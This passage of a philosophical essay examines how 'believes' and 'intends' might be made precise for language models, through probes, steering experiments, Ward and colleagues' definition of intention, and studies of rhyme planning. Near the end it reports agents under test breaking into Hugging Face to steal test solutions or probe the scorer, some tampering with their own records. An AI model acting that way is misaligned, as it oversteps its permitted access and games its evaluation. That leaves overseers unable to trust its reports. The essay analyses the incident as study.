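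Credence is exact, fairly simple and very fruitful, because all of decision theory uses it. It is less similar to the ordinary word "believes", because people mostly say that someone believes a thing or doesn't, without giving a number. The obvious fix is to say that someone believes anything in which her credence is above some cut-off, but the lottery paradox, which Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows a problem with this definition.

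In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, Anna's credence that any given ticket will lose is 0.999. If the cut-off for belief is a credence of 0.99, she believes of each ticket that it will lose. If she also believes whatever follows from her beliefs taken together, she believes that all the tickets will lose, although she is certain that one will win. The same problem arises for any cut-off t below 1 if the lottery has more than 1/(1 − t) tickets. A cut-off of 0.9999, for example, fails with more than 10,000 tickets.

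Kyburg gave up the rule that someone who believes two claims should also believe their conjunction. But people rely on that rule whenever they use two beliefs in one inference. Suppose the cut-off for belief is a credence of 0.9, and someone has credence 0.92 that snow in the mountains will make the train late and 0.92 that there is snow in the mountains. The laws of probability allow her credence in both together to be as low as 0.84, so she may believe each premise without believing that the train will be late.

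Single claims also pose a problem. Before the draw, most people would say their lottery ticket will almost certainly lose, but would hesitate to say they believe it will. Yet they readily believe a football result from a newspaper that misprints one result in 500. Their credence in the football result is 0.998, lower than their credence of 0.999 that the ticket will lose.

Hannes Leitgeb answers by requiring stability as well as confidence. Roughly, someone believes a claim if her credence in it would stay above one half no matter what she learned that was compatible with it. Anna's credence that ticket 7 will lose is not stable, because it would drop from 0.999 to 0.5 if she learned that the winner is either 7 or 8.

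Requiring stability causes a problem if we let her learn odd things. Suppose her credence that the Danube is longer than the Rhine is 0.999, and she learns that either it isn't longer or a coin has just landed heads twenty times in a row. The Danube could still be longer, but twenty heads in a row are so unlikely that her credence falls below 0.001. To count her as a believer, we have to leave the coin out of the possibilities we consider, and which possibilities matter depends on the conversation, as it did with the child and the Pilgrims.

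*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) applies formal theories of probability to the internal representations of language models. Its experiments use factual claims that are true, false or neither. Exact coherence was rare, which is unsurprising, since nothing in training explicitly requires it. The paper therefore treats stability as a matter of degree. Two claims on which a model is equally accurate and equally confident may differ in how easily new context would change the model's judgment of them. A single credence doesn't capture this difference, which is close to the one between Geraldine and a man who simply has no idea about his son.

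### Accuracy

Herrmann and Levinstein look for a representation in the network that tags a sentence as true or false, or as true to some degree, and that the model can use in generating text. They set four requirements for counting such a representation as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A representation is accurate if a probe's readings of it are mostly right on questions we would expect the model to get right. A researcher can measure this by counting correct yes-or-no tags or, for credences, by averaging a score such as Brier's. Herrmann and Levinstein reason that true beliefs are worth attributing because they help explain why a model performs well. The test sentences must concern settled matters of fact, which excludes "humans have free will" and most of economics, although we would especially like to probe models on such questions.

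A state can fail this requirement and meet the other three. A model might be trained only on an archive in which someone has reversed every comparison, so that the Rhine is always longer than the Danube and Belgium always larger than France. Its tag could be consistent, work the same way for rivers and countries, and guide everything the model writes, but still be wrong in nearly every case. Most people would say that this model has beliefs, though false ones.

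Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge this difficulty and consider requiring only that the tag be reasonable given the training text. They grant that philosophers may find this standard more appealing, but they prefer accuracy because it is much easier to test and because true beliefs are what explain success. They allow that models trained on specially prepared text might need the reasonableness standard instead. Accuracy is therefore a good way to find belief-like states in ordinary models, but it is hardly part of what believing is.

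A probe can also easily be accurate by accident, because on any usable list of sentences, "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by most scientists". In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that were more than 80 per cent accurate on common facts, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, even after they trained the probes on other negated sentences.

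### Coherence

Coherence requires consistency or, for credences, at least rough agreement with the laws of probability. Rewording a sentence without changing its meaning should not change its tag. Combinations of sentences should also have tags. If a probe can read the model's tag for "Paris is in France" and for "Proust was a French author", it should also be able to read a tag for the two sentences joined by "and".

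Researchers can measure part of this without knowing any of the answers. Collin Burns and colleagues did so in 2022 with a probe that gives each claim a value q(E) and its negation a value q(not E), and that they trained to make the following sum small:

(q(E) + q(not E) − 1)² + min(q(E), q(not E))²

*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) explains the two terms. The left term measures incoherence, since the two values should add up to 1. The right term pushes the probe away from undecided values. The total is zero only when one value is 1 and the other is 0. Values of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Values of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly coherent but undecided, and give 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

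A probe that marks every truth as false and every falsehood as true also scores zero, a perfect result, so the formula can't distinguish a model's beliefs from their exact opposites. It also can't distinguish truth from any other property that a claim has exactly when its negation lacks it. Being believed by most Westerners is close enough to such a property to pass. Herrmann and Levinstein found the method fragile in practice, and they expect that longer lists of logical combinations would still leave many rival structures.

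*How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* suggests, among other remedies, replacing the single probe with several, because a model's beliefs, if it has any, may come from several rules of thumb that sometimes conflict. If every probe gives a coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, the model has a coherent belief about the coin. If no set of probes can be made to agree on a claim, the model may have no belief about it, or the probes may have missed the right rules.

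Suppose a tag fails only coherence. It is right about simple sentences on every subject, and changing it changes the model's answers. But it marks "The Danube is longer than the Rhine" as true and "The Rhine is shorter than the Danube" as false, and it is wrong about most sentences containing "and" or "not". Its accuracy is excellent on a test made up of simple sentences. Still, one would hesitate to say that the model believes the Danube is longer, because the tag seems to track the wording rather than what the sentence says about the rivers.

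### Uniformity

A belief-like representation should also be the same across subjects and readable by the same method. Researchers can test this by fitting a probe on sentences about cities and trying it on sentences about numbers, or by fitting a separate probe on each set and comparing the probes' directions.

In some networks, a true sentence about rivers might raise a certain activation and a true sentence about numbers lower it, with later layers adjusting for the difference. Within each subject, the activation could be an accurate and consistent marker of truth that the network uses, but a probe fitted on sentences about rivers would mistake true sentences about numbers for false ones, and false for true. Herrmann and Levinstein say that such a network would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single belief-like representation. The example fits their list of criteria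 slightly awkwardly, because the network must also handle sentences that mix the subjects, such as "The Danube is longer than the Rhine and seven is larger than two". If it can't, it fails coherence as well.

They admit that uniformity depends partly on researchers' methods, since a scattered representation is hard to find and read, and better techniques could change that. For instance, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that probes read logically complex sentences better at later layers. If someone turned this into a rule for choosing the layer, one method would again cover all the sentences. A network could then fail uniformity one year and pass the next without any change in its weights. That would be absurd in an account of what belief is, but it is acceptable in an explication, because an explication is a tool and "hard to read with present methods" is a fair complaint against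 a tool.

Results on real models have been mixed. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction of truth differed even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. A year later, Bürger and colleagues found representations of truth that covered both, but they occupied several dimensions instead of one. According to Vicidomini (2026), the signal lies along a single axis for familiar facts and spreads across more dimensions as facts become less familiar. This is a problem because uniformity was meant to let researchers fit a probe where they know the answers and then use it where they don't. If the signal spreads in the same way on unfamiliar questions, the probe will be least reliable on the questions researchers most need it for.

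*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) showed that truth directions are also sensitive to the text before a sentence, and Lampinen and colleagues later saw one reverse during a conversation. Herrmann and Levinstein set no requirement for how beliefs change over time. They think it may be reasonable to expect some beliefs to survive new information within a conversation, but the context can also contain good evidence that a believer should respond to.

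### Use

Finally, the model has to use the tag to compute its output, in a role appropriate for belief. The clearest failure is a tag that has no effect on the output. For example, a network might have one activation that records whether a sentence is true and another that records how often similar sentences occurred in training. If the later layers give the truth activation a weight of zero and answer "Yes" whenever similar sentences were frequent, a probe could still read an accurate, coherent and uniform tag from the network.

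To test whether a model uses the tag, researchers change the tag and check whether the model's output changes. In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. A researcher then pushes the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the tag.

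*When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that an internal signal of whether an answer is correct predicts when a model will retract an answer it has just given, even when the signal doesn't match the facts. Pushing the activations towards "correct" suppressed retractions, and pushing them towards "incorrect" strongly promoted them. After a push towards "incorrect", models also attended more to the answer they had given, and instead of stopping there, they tended first to add information that could serve as a check, such as the birthplace of the person they had named. These effects look more like doubt than a change in one word would.

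Other signals fail the test. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, on medical exam questions. Researchers could read a signal from the activations, but adding a fixed direction to the activations did not correct the models' errors. As *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out, reading and steering together make a stricter test than either alone. But a failure to steer is harder to interpret than a success, because the model may not use the signal, or may use it in a way that adding a fixed direction doesn't imitate.

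Use is also harder to test for belief than for grammatical number, where an edit from plural to singular should change the next verb. A belief allows no such simple prediction because its effects depend on other factors, such as the model's aims. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a model that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive would both do better with true beliefs, but would write opposite things.

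### Whether the criteria are exact

Herrmann and Levinstein say that all four requirements come in degrees, and that the more a representation satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as belief-like. They give no cut-offs and no rule for weighing one requirement against another. A tag that is 95 per cent accurate but barely used can't be ranked against one that is 75 per cent accurate and determines every answer without first deciding how much accuracy and use each count.

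A researcher could make the requirements exact by asking for 90 per cent accuracy on a published list of sentences, an average incoherence below 0.02, a loss of at most five points when the probe moves to a new subject, and a changed answer in at least 80 per cent of edits. But nothing in the concept of belief would favour these thresholds over slightly different ones, so the vagueness of "believes" would remain in the choice of what counts as "accurate enough" and "used enough".

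A precise substitute is still an improvement. Two researchers who disagree about whether a model believes something may not know what they disagree about. If they disagree about whether 85 per cent is enough, they at least agree about the measurement, and a third person can check which threshold predicts behaviour better. Carnap asked for exact rules but never said that only one set could be right.

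A more serious worry is that the criteria mention belief. The accuracy criterion requires tags to be accurate where we expect the model to have true beliefs, and the use criterion requires the model to use them in a way appropriate for belief. A reader without the everyday concept couldn't apply either criterion, so they are better understood as conditions for judging a candidate than as a definition. They also apply to a whole system of tags, and don't specify how high a sentence's tag must be before the model believes it. We again need a cut-off for that, and if the tags are credences, the cut-off brings back the lottery paradox.

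In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied the four criteria to language models that predict text from left to right. They fitted linear probes to the residual stream, the running list of numbers at each position that successive layers revise, and to single attention heads, the separate units within a layer that each move information between positions. Their probes were "controlled", which in this field usually means that a researcher checks them against probes fitted to meaningless labels, in case a probe does well by memorising.

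Large models did well on accuracy. On use, pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Mendozza and Søgaard measured coherence with calibrated probes and by testing probes on other datasets, and found it only moderate. On uniformity, probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that held across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads.

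The uniformity result is encouraging for anyone who wants a usable probe, but it shows only that one direction serves many subjects when the training data include many subjects. A probe fitted on rivers alone might not find that direction. The moderate coherence is consistent with the work on graded stability, where exact coherence was rare. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can maintain propositional attitudes according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as a minimal functionalism. Someone who thinks belief requires more than the right causal role could accept all their measurements and still reject that conclusion.

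### Representing a belief and having one

A historian who writes that Ptolemy believed the Sun goes round the Earth represents Ptolemy's belief without sharing it. Language models also have to distinguish representing a belief from holding it, and a probe that confused the two would attribute to a model the opinions of everyone described in its input.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." Capable models answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna believes the cup is and "red" when asked what colour it really is. To find out how, the researchers ran a model on two texts with different colours, copied a small part of its activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed. The part they copied was a few directions in the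 space of activation vectors, and they used a search procedure to find the directions for which the copying worked best.

They found one such part that holds the colour, and called it the value slot. Copying "red" into it changes the answer about Anna from "blue" to "red". A slot located with questions about belief also controlled the answers about reality, which suggests that it does not contain Anna's belief in particular. Its effect on the answers about reality was 87 to 95 per cent as large as its effect on the answers about belief, depending on the model.

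The difference between belief and reality lay at the end of the question, in what Steele and colleagues call a router. They copied activations from a text about another object, in a third colour, into the last word of a question that the model would normally answer with the cup's real colour. The answer changed to the colour Anna believed the cup to be, and never to the third colour. The copied activations therefore specified whose view to report, but not a colour. A separate router did the same for reality. Removing the belief router from the model OLMo-2 reduced correct answers about the character's belief from 96 per cent to zero, while removing random directions made almost no difference.

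One control experiment shows again why use has to be a separate requirement. At the word for the colour, a linear probe perfectly separated clauses about Anna's belief from clauses about reality, but the slot that controlled the answer did not depend on this information.

The slot also holds the right colour when the text never states the belief. If Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, the model has to infer that Carol thinks it is blue. Reversing who saw what reversed the model's answer in about 99 per cent of cases. Models with 3 billion weights failed at this or did it unreliably, but models with 7 billion succeeded.

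The models have an elaborate mechanism for tracking what Anna believes, but this gives us no reason to say that they believe the cup is blue. If they believe anything here, they believe that Anna believes the cup is blue. A coherent tag would mark "Anna believes the cup is blue" as true and "the cup is blue" as false.

The other answer, "red", isn't necessarily the model's own belief either, because there is no cup. The model reports what is real according to the text, as a reader of a novel can say who committed the murder without believing that anybody died. Separating the model's view from the text's would require a text that contradicts what the model learned in training, such as "Anna believes the Rhine is the longest river in Germany. In reality the Elbe is longer than the Rhine and the Danube." If the model answered "the Elbe" when asked what is true in the text, but planned a cruise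 on the assumption that the Danube is longer, there would be three views to distinguish: Anna's, the text's, and the one used to plan the cruise. Only the last would be a good candidate for the model's own.

Steele and colleagues do not say whether anything they found meets the four criteria for belief. Their texts test which colour a model names, not whether it can predict what Anna will do. The same distinction matters for the role-play experiments, where a model may register what Darwin would have said without holding any of it true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* acknowledges another possibility that is hard to rule out, which is that a probe's outputs reflect beliefs that are merely common among people.

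### A running log of attitudes

Chalmers's thought log is more ambitious than a test for one belief at a time. It would take a full description of an AI system's computation, with facts about its surroundings where they matter, and list the system's attitudes as they come and go. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgment, with credence 0.8, that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of moving it there, and then the move.

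A complete log is impossible if a system has infinitely many attitudes. Someone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Belgium is large, and any other claim could follow the "or". Chalmers suggests recording only occurrent attitudes, or only the most important ones, or letting users search for what they need. Better versions would also record the mechanism behind each entry and the system's reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that produced it.

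Chalmers allows the entries to be what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which don't require a mind, rather than beliefs and goals in the full everyday sense. A thermostat has them, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is explication with little concern for similarity to the everyday concepts, and it avoids the dispute over whether AI systems have minds. He also thinks that several notions are close to "believes", and that disputes over which of them is really belief are partly about words.

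He is optimistic because philosophers have partial theories of what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Most appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or use (what it causes). Theories based on information work well for perception, as when a neuron fires in response to edges at a certain angle, but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Theories based on use handle abstract concepts better, though they often leave several interpretations open. Accuracy and use in Herrmann and Levinstein's list roughly correspond to these two ideas.

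Chalmers reviewed four methods in early 2025, and each supplies a different part of the log. Causal tracing locates a stored fact. Researchers give a model "The Eiffel Tower is in", scramble the activations for the tower so that the model no longer answers "Paris", and then restore the original activations piece by piece until the answer returns. They can then edit the layer they find so that the model answers "Rome" and advises people to fly there to see the tower. But the edited model doesn't name the Eiffel Tower when the text begins "Rome has a tower called". A person who came to believe that the tower was in Rome could complete both sentences, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

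A probe tests whether a network's activations represent a chosen proposition as true. One group trained a network on the board game Othello and could read from its activations whether a given square held a black piece. When they changed the activations to indicate a white piece, the network's moves fit a white piece instead. But someone has to choose each proposition in advance and know in enough cases whether it is true. Jiahai Feng and colleagues reduced this problem in 2024 by probing for parts of propositions. One probe finds names, another finds countries, and a third detects which name the network has bound to which country. Together they allow the log to include "Greg lives in Italy" without a probe made for that sentence.

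Sparse autoencoders can find patterns in a network's activations that nobody thought to look for. They are small additional networks that re-express an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. In a study of the model Claude 3 Sonnet, the longest list had 34 million entries, with around 100 active at a time, and many entries seemed to correspond to a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But a list of active concepts, such as "Danube", "Rhine" and "longer", is not a list of attitudes such as beliefs or intentions.

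Models that reason in writing before they answer come closest to producing a log themselves, since their reasoning contains whole propositions, goals and sometimes probabilities. If the written reasoning were faithful, it would supply much of that log. But experiments in 2023 found that it often misstates why a model gave its answer, and it probably leaves out a good deal.

Combining the methods would help with some of these gaps. Autoencoders could find the concepts, binding probes could assemble them into propositions, and interventions could check that the model uses the result. The log would also need something like the router, or it would record Anna's blue cup among the model's own judgments. None of the methods reliably identifies the kind of attitude. A probe fitted to true and false sentences has not been trained to distinguish beliefs from goals. In Chalmers's example, it might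 not distinguish a system that believes that members of some group are often refused loans from one that has this as its goal.

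## Precise substitutes for "intends"

A system could have the goal of refusing loans to some group without intending to refuse them. Someone who wants to write a novel may never have decided to write one, and may also want things that would prevent it, such as keeping every evening free. If she intends to write it, she has decided to, at least for now, and has some idea of how to go about it. A precise substitute for "intends" therefore has to cover a goal, a plan and a commitment. It also has to separate what she aims at from what she only foresees, such as a sore back from sitting at a desk.

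### Bob's garage

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a distinct kind of state, part of a plan, rather than a combination of beliefs and desires. Plans usually start out incomplete, and people fill in the steps later. Plans are also fairly stable, because people don't reconsider a decision without a reason.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an action with both an aim and a side effect. Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He may be equally sure of both outcomes, but he intends only to get the money.

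On Bratman's account, the difference lies in what Bob does about each outcome. Because he intends to get the money, he has to work out how, so he buys petrol and checks the terms of his policy. He also drops plans that would get in the way, such as cancelling the insurance, and if the first match goes out he strikes another. He does none of this for the car, so if Alice drives away before the fire starts, he won't ask her to come back.

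### The definition in words and symbols

Ward and colleagues turn the distinction into a test. An agent intended to cause an outcome with an action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still want to start the fire if something else were going to destroy the car.

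Their full definition compares policies, which are rules for what the agent does in each situation. Its central condition is

E_π[ΣU] ≤ E_π̂[ΣU_(Y_π|W)]

Here π is the policy the agent follows and π̂ is another it could have followed. ΣU is the sum of everything the agent values, and E is the average over the ways chance could turn out, weighted by their probability. Y is a set of variables that includes the outcome we are asking about. The left side is what the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if each variable in Y still had the value that π would have given it in the circumstances W.

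The circumstances we are asking about must also belong to W, and no smaller choice of Y or W may satisfy the inequality.

W matters when an outcome sometimes happens by itself. In another of their examples, an algorithm recommends addictive videos so that a user keeps watching. If he falls asleep with the app running, viewing time accumulates whatever the algorithm recommends, so in those circumstances it doesn't intend him to "watch".

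Bob's decision involves no chance, so we can ignore W. Suppose that the insurance pays 50,000 euros, the garage is worth 20,000 to him, and the loss of Alice's car bothers him as much as losing 5,000. Burning the garage is then worth 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 thousand euros to him. The alternative is to do nothing:

| What we guarantee if Bob does nothing | Value to Bob (thousand euros) | At least 25? |
|---|---|---|
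| Nothing | 0 | no |
| The insurance money | 50 | yes |
| The destruction of the car | −5 | no |
| The money and the destruction of the car | 45 | yes |
| The garage burns down by itself | 50 − 20 − 5 = 25 | yes |

Bob therefore intends to get the money. Guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction also passes the test, but guaranteeing the money alone is enough, so the car's destruction isn't in any smallest set and Bob doesn't intend it. He does intend the garage to burn down, although he would rather keep it, because that is how he gets the money. Ward and colleagues count this as a merit of their definition and cite Bratman for the related idea that someone who intends an end also intends the necessary means.

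The definition also sets an exact threshold where the ordinary word is vague. Suppose that Bob hates Alice, and that seeing her car burn would be worth 19,000 euros to him. The fire is now worth 49,000 to him, but doing nothing would be worth 50,000 if he were guaranteed the money anyway, so under the definition he still doesn't intend to destroy the car. If seeing it burn were worth 21,000, the fire would be worth 51,000, and guaranteeing the money alone would no longer make doing nothing as good as setting the fire. Guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would, so he would intend both. The threshold is 20,000 because above that figure he would sacrifice the garage just to destroy the car. That threshold is reasonable, but many people would say that Bob intends to destroy the car at 19,000 too.

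The result also depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Take the AI agent that switches off a website's security check to make the pages load faster. The loss of security is a side effect if the modeller treats "the check is off" and "the site is less secure" as two variables, but it is intended if the modeller treats them as one. The mathematics is exact in both models but doesn't determine which one to use.

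### From a causal model to a network

The definition uses the agent's values and a causal model, which is a diagram of which variables affect which. The model is supposed to be the agent's own picture of its situation, which is hard to find in a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and checks whether the agent acts differently. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every such change to its situation and prefers its policy to the alternative only when its policy does strictly better.

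Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural version on OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

In another, less successful trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it and named the explosive. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it saw the name, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed usually gives it other information too,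 so it is hard to know which of the two changed its behaviour.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) considers such sensitivity to wording potentially the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. It mentions two possible replies. The first treats each conversation as a separate agent with its own goals, and the second looks for a stable goal behind the varied behaviour, such as pleasing the user. If the first reply is right, a model's commitments end with the conversation. The paper finds the evidence inconclusive.

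Neither version of the definition mentions activations, and very different networks could pass the behavioural test. To apply the definition to a network's activations, a researcher would have to find a state that represents the outcome and then show how the network uses it. If the network doesn't use the state, the state is only a represented outcome. The state might also be a prediction of what the network is about to do. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that "I am going to be sick" normally expresses a prediction, while "I am going to take a walk" normally expresses an intention.

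This distinction between predicting and intending is hard to apply to a language model, because the same probabilities both predict the next word and determine what the model writes. But the two can still differ in how they respond to an obstacle. If the road to the station is closed, someone who intends to get there by noon looks for another road, while someone who only predicted that she would changes her prediction.

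### A rhyme word before the line

The best-known evidence of planning in activations concerns poems. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. When given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to write the second line without planning and choose a rhyme only at the end. They trained a second network to imitate the model's units, using features like those that sparse autoencoders find. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

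They then changed these features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the middle of the line changed to suit "habit". They also injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After a line about the moon's gentle light, for example, "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green." In the carrot poem, changing the features worked only at the line break.

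Changing the state changes both the last word and the words that lead up to it, so the state is more than a represented outcome. But it could still be a prediction. Anthropic trained the model to predict text by human poets, who often choose a rhyme first and write towards it. A good predictor of such text would guess the rhyme at the line break and use that guess to predict the words in between. When the same network writes a poem, its guess about the ending helps to produce that ending.

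A poet who intended to rhyme would have rejected "green", which doesn't rhyme with "light", but the model wrote a sensible line leading to it. This might mean that nothing in the model checks the chosen word against the larger aim, as Bratman's account would require, or only that the researchers' intervention was strong enough to override the check. A better test of commitment would leave the features unchanged and force a few awkward words into the second line. The state would look like an intention if the model then found another way to reach "rabbit", and more like a prediction if it switched to whatever word was now most likely.

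Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. The "green" feature also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text, so its activation alone doesn't show whether the model is reading the word or planning to write it.

### Later evidence on plans and goals

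*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) offers an exact substitute for "intends" by defining when a model is planning for a future word. A feature encodes the future word if that word is among the K words the feature most strongly promotes. The feature influences the words leading up to it if subtracting α times the feature's direction from the activations changes them. The model is planning for the word if a single feature meets both conditions. The definition depends on the choice of K and α, but a larger problem is that any change in the earlier words counts, even if the subtraction merely garbles the sentence.

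Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, also require that the representation cause the future word and make the model choose earlier words that prepare for it. They note that a probe could predict the later outputs of a program that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though the program needs no plan.

They tested Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must choose between "a" and "an" before it can write "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion weights chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. Switching off the "accountant" features made "an" less likely. In cases that a model had got wrong, multiplying these features by five made "an" more likely. The effect was much weaker when the researchers froze the other features, so the "accountant"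 features work partly through those other features. The coming word does shape the one before it, but a plan one word long leaves almost no room for commitment, so it seems more natural to call this a prediction that the model uses.

Their results on couplets were weaker. Changing rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models produce a new rhyme up to about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 per cent. But the words leading to the new rhyme prepared for it no better than the original words did. The state controlled how the line ended but did not organise the steps towards that ending, so it was at most a goal without a plan. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports more positive results from 23 open models, in which steering altered both the planned words and the words leading to them. One of its tasks, choosing "an" before "elephant", is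 about as short as the accountant task, which may explain part of the difference.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, show that a probe can mislead. In the largest models of three families, a linear probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. They then replaced the activations there with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B followed the replacement, switching to the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time at the most effective layer (95 per cent interval 48 to 78, from only five pairs of couplets). In the other models, including a Llama with 70 billion weights, the replacement had almost no effect. Those models kept using the last word of the first line, so the probe had found only a represented outcome at the line break.

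Even in Gemma, the state may not represent a chosen word. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the end of the first line to the line break, and replacing that information changes the family of rhymes. The state could therefore represent only the constraint "rhyme with *fright*", without a plan to meet it by using "night".

Agents that act over many steps would be a better test, since commitment matters more there. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to predict the actions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The best probe predicted the next action correctly 66 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best accuracy for predicting all of the next five actions was 7.3 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Without a test of whether the agent uses this information to choose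 its actions, these results are evidence only of a represented outcome.

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) comes closer to Bratman's idea. An ideal agent writing a sorting program would commit to a sub-goal, such as merging two sorted halves, keep it active while pursuing it, and then move on. The study looks for a state that encodes the next sub-goal separately from the code the model is about to write. Such a state would be harder to dismiss as a prediction of the next few words, because many programs can achieve the same sub-goal. To show commitment, it would also have to persist after a failed attempt and lead the model to try different code.

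### What seemed to motivate OpenAI's agents

People who need to know what an AI system was trying to do can't always wait for such experiments. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was putting through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged instead that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the automated scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

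The two accounts differ about which outcome was the aim, as people might about Bob's fire. The same break-in could have produced both solutions and information about the scorer. METR based its judgement on the agents' messages to one another, their recorded actions and the reasoning they wrote as they worked, not on their activations.

Some of this evidence resembles Ward and colleagues' behavioural test, although it wasn't designed as one. The agents had already worked out how to produce the codes meant to prove success, but they attacked anyway because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. Many were also very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions. This makes METR's interpretation plausible. However, written reasoning can misstate a model's reasons, some agents had tampered with parts of their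 records, and METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

About 700 agents took part, and they may not all have had the same aim. METR's "mainly" also allows that a single agent had more than one aim. Ward and colleagues' definition can represent several aims but can't rank them. If an agent would have continued the attack after getting only the solutions or only the information about the scorer, and would have stopped only once it had both, by their definition it intended to get both.

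## When several precise descriptions fit equally well

OpenAI and METR attributed different aims to the agents in the same break-in, and each explanation fits much of what the agents did. Such a dispute can stay open because the evidence is thin, in which case a fuller record would show which outcome the agents were after. It can also stay open because "aim" is vague. Even with a complete record, the agents may have cared about the solutions just enough for speakers to disagree about whether they were aiming at them. Or both explanations might fit every fact about the agents, including facts nobody will ever collect, so that nothing makes one right and the other wrong.

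People easily confuse these situations because we might say "we can't tell" in any of them. But more data helps only if the evidence is thin, and choosing an exact sense for a word helps only if the word is vague. Philosophers say that evidence underdetermines a question if it fits several answers, and that the question is indeterminate if no fact decides between them. On most views, vagueness also produces indeterminacy, but only in borderline cases. The more radical kind, in which several precise descriptions fit equally well, would affect even cases that look clear.

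### Two probes and one disputed state

We can apply two linear probes, each with a cut-off of 0, to the two activations of the earlier toy network. The straight probe has weights (1, 0) and the tilted probe has weights (0.8, 0.6).

| Activations | Straight probe | Tilted probe |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3, "yes" | 3.6, "yes" |
| (−3, −2) | −3, "no" | −3.6, "no" |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5, "yes" | −0.2, "no" |

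If all the labelled examples lie near the first two states, both probes are perfectly accurate on them. They disagree about (0.5, −1), and we can't tell from the formulas alone what kind of disagreement it is.

Suppose the later layers compute one quantity from the two activations and use it for everything, from answering questions to planning cruises. The probes are then competing hypotheses about that quantity. A researcher can test them by raising the second activation from −1 to 0 and leaving the first unchanged. The straight probe's value stays at 0.5, while the tilted probe's value rises from −0.2 to 0.4. If the model's answer changes from "No" to "Yes", the straight probe does not measure the quantity the network uses.

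Suppose the network answers questions with the straight quantity and plans cruises with the tilted one. At (0.5, −1), its answer is that the Danube is longer, but it books a Rhine cruise for a customer who wanted the longer river. The researcher may know everything about this network and still not know whether to say that it believes the Danube is longer. Here the two probes are better understood as two ways of making "believes" precise. They agree on the clear cases, and existing usage doesn't determine which one is correct.

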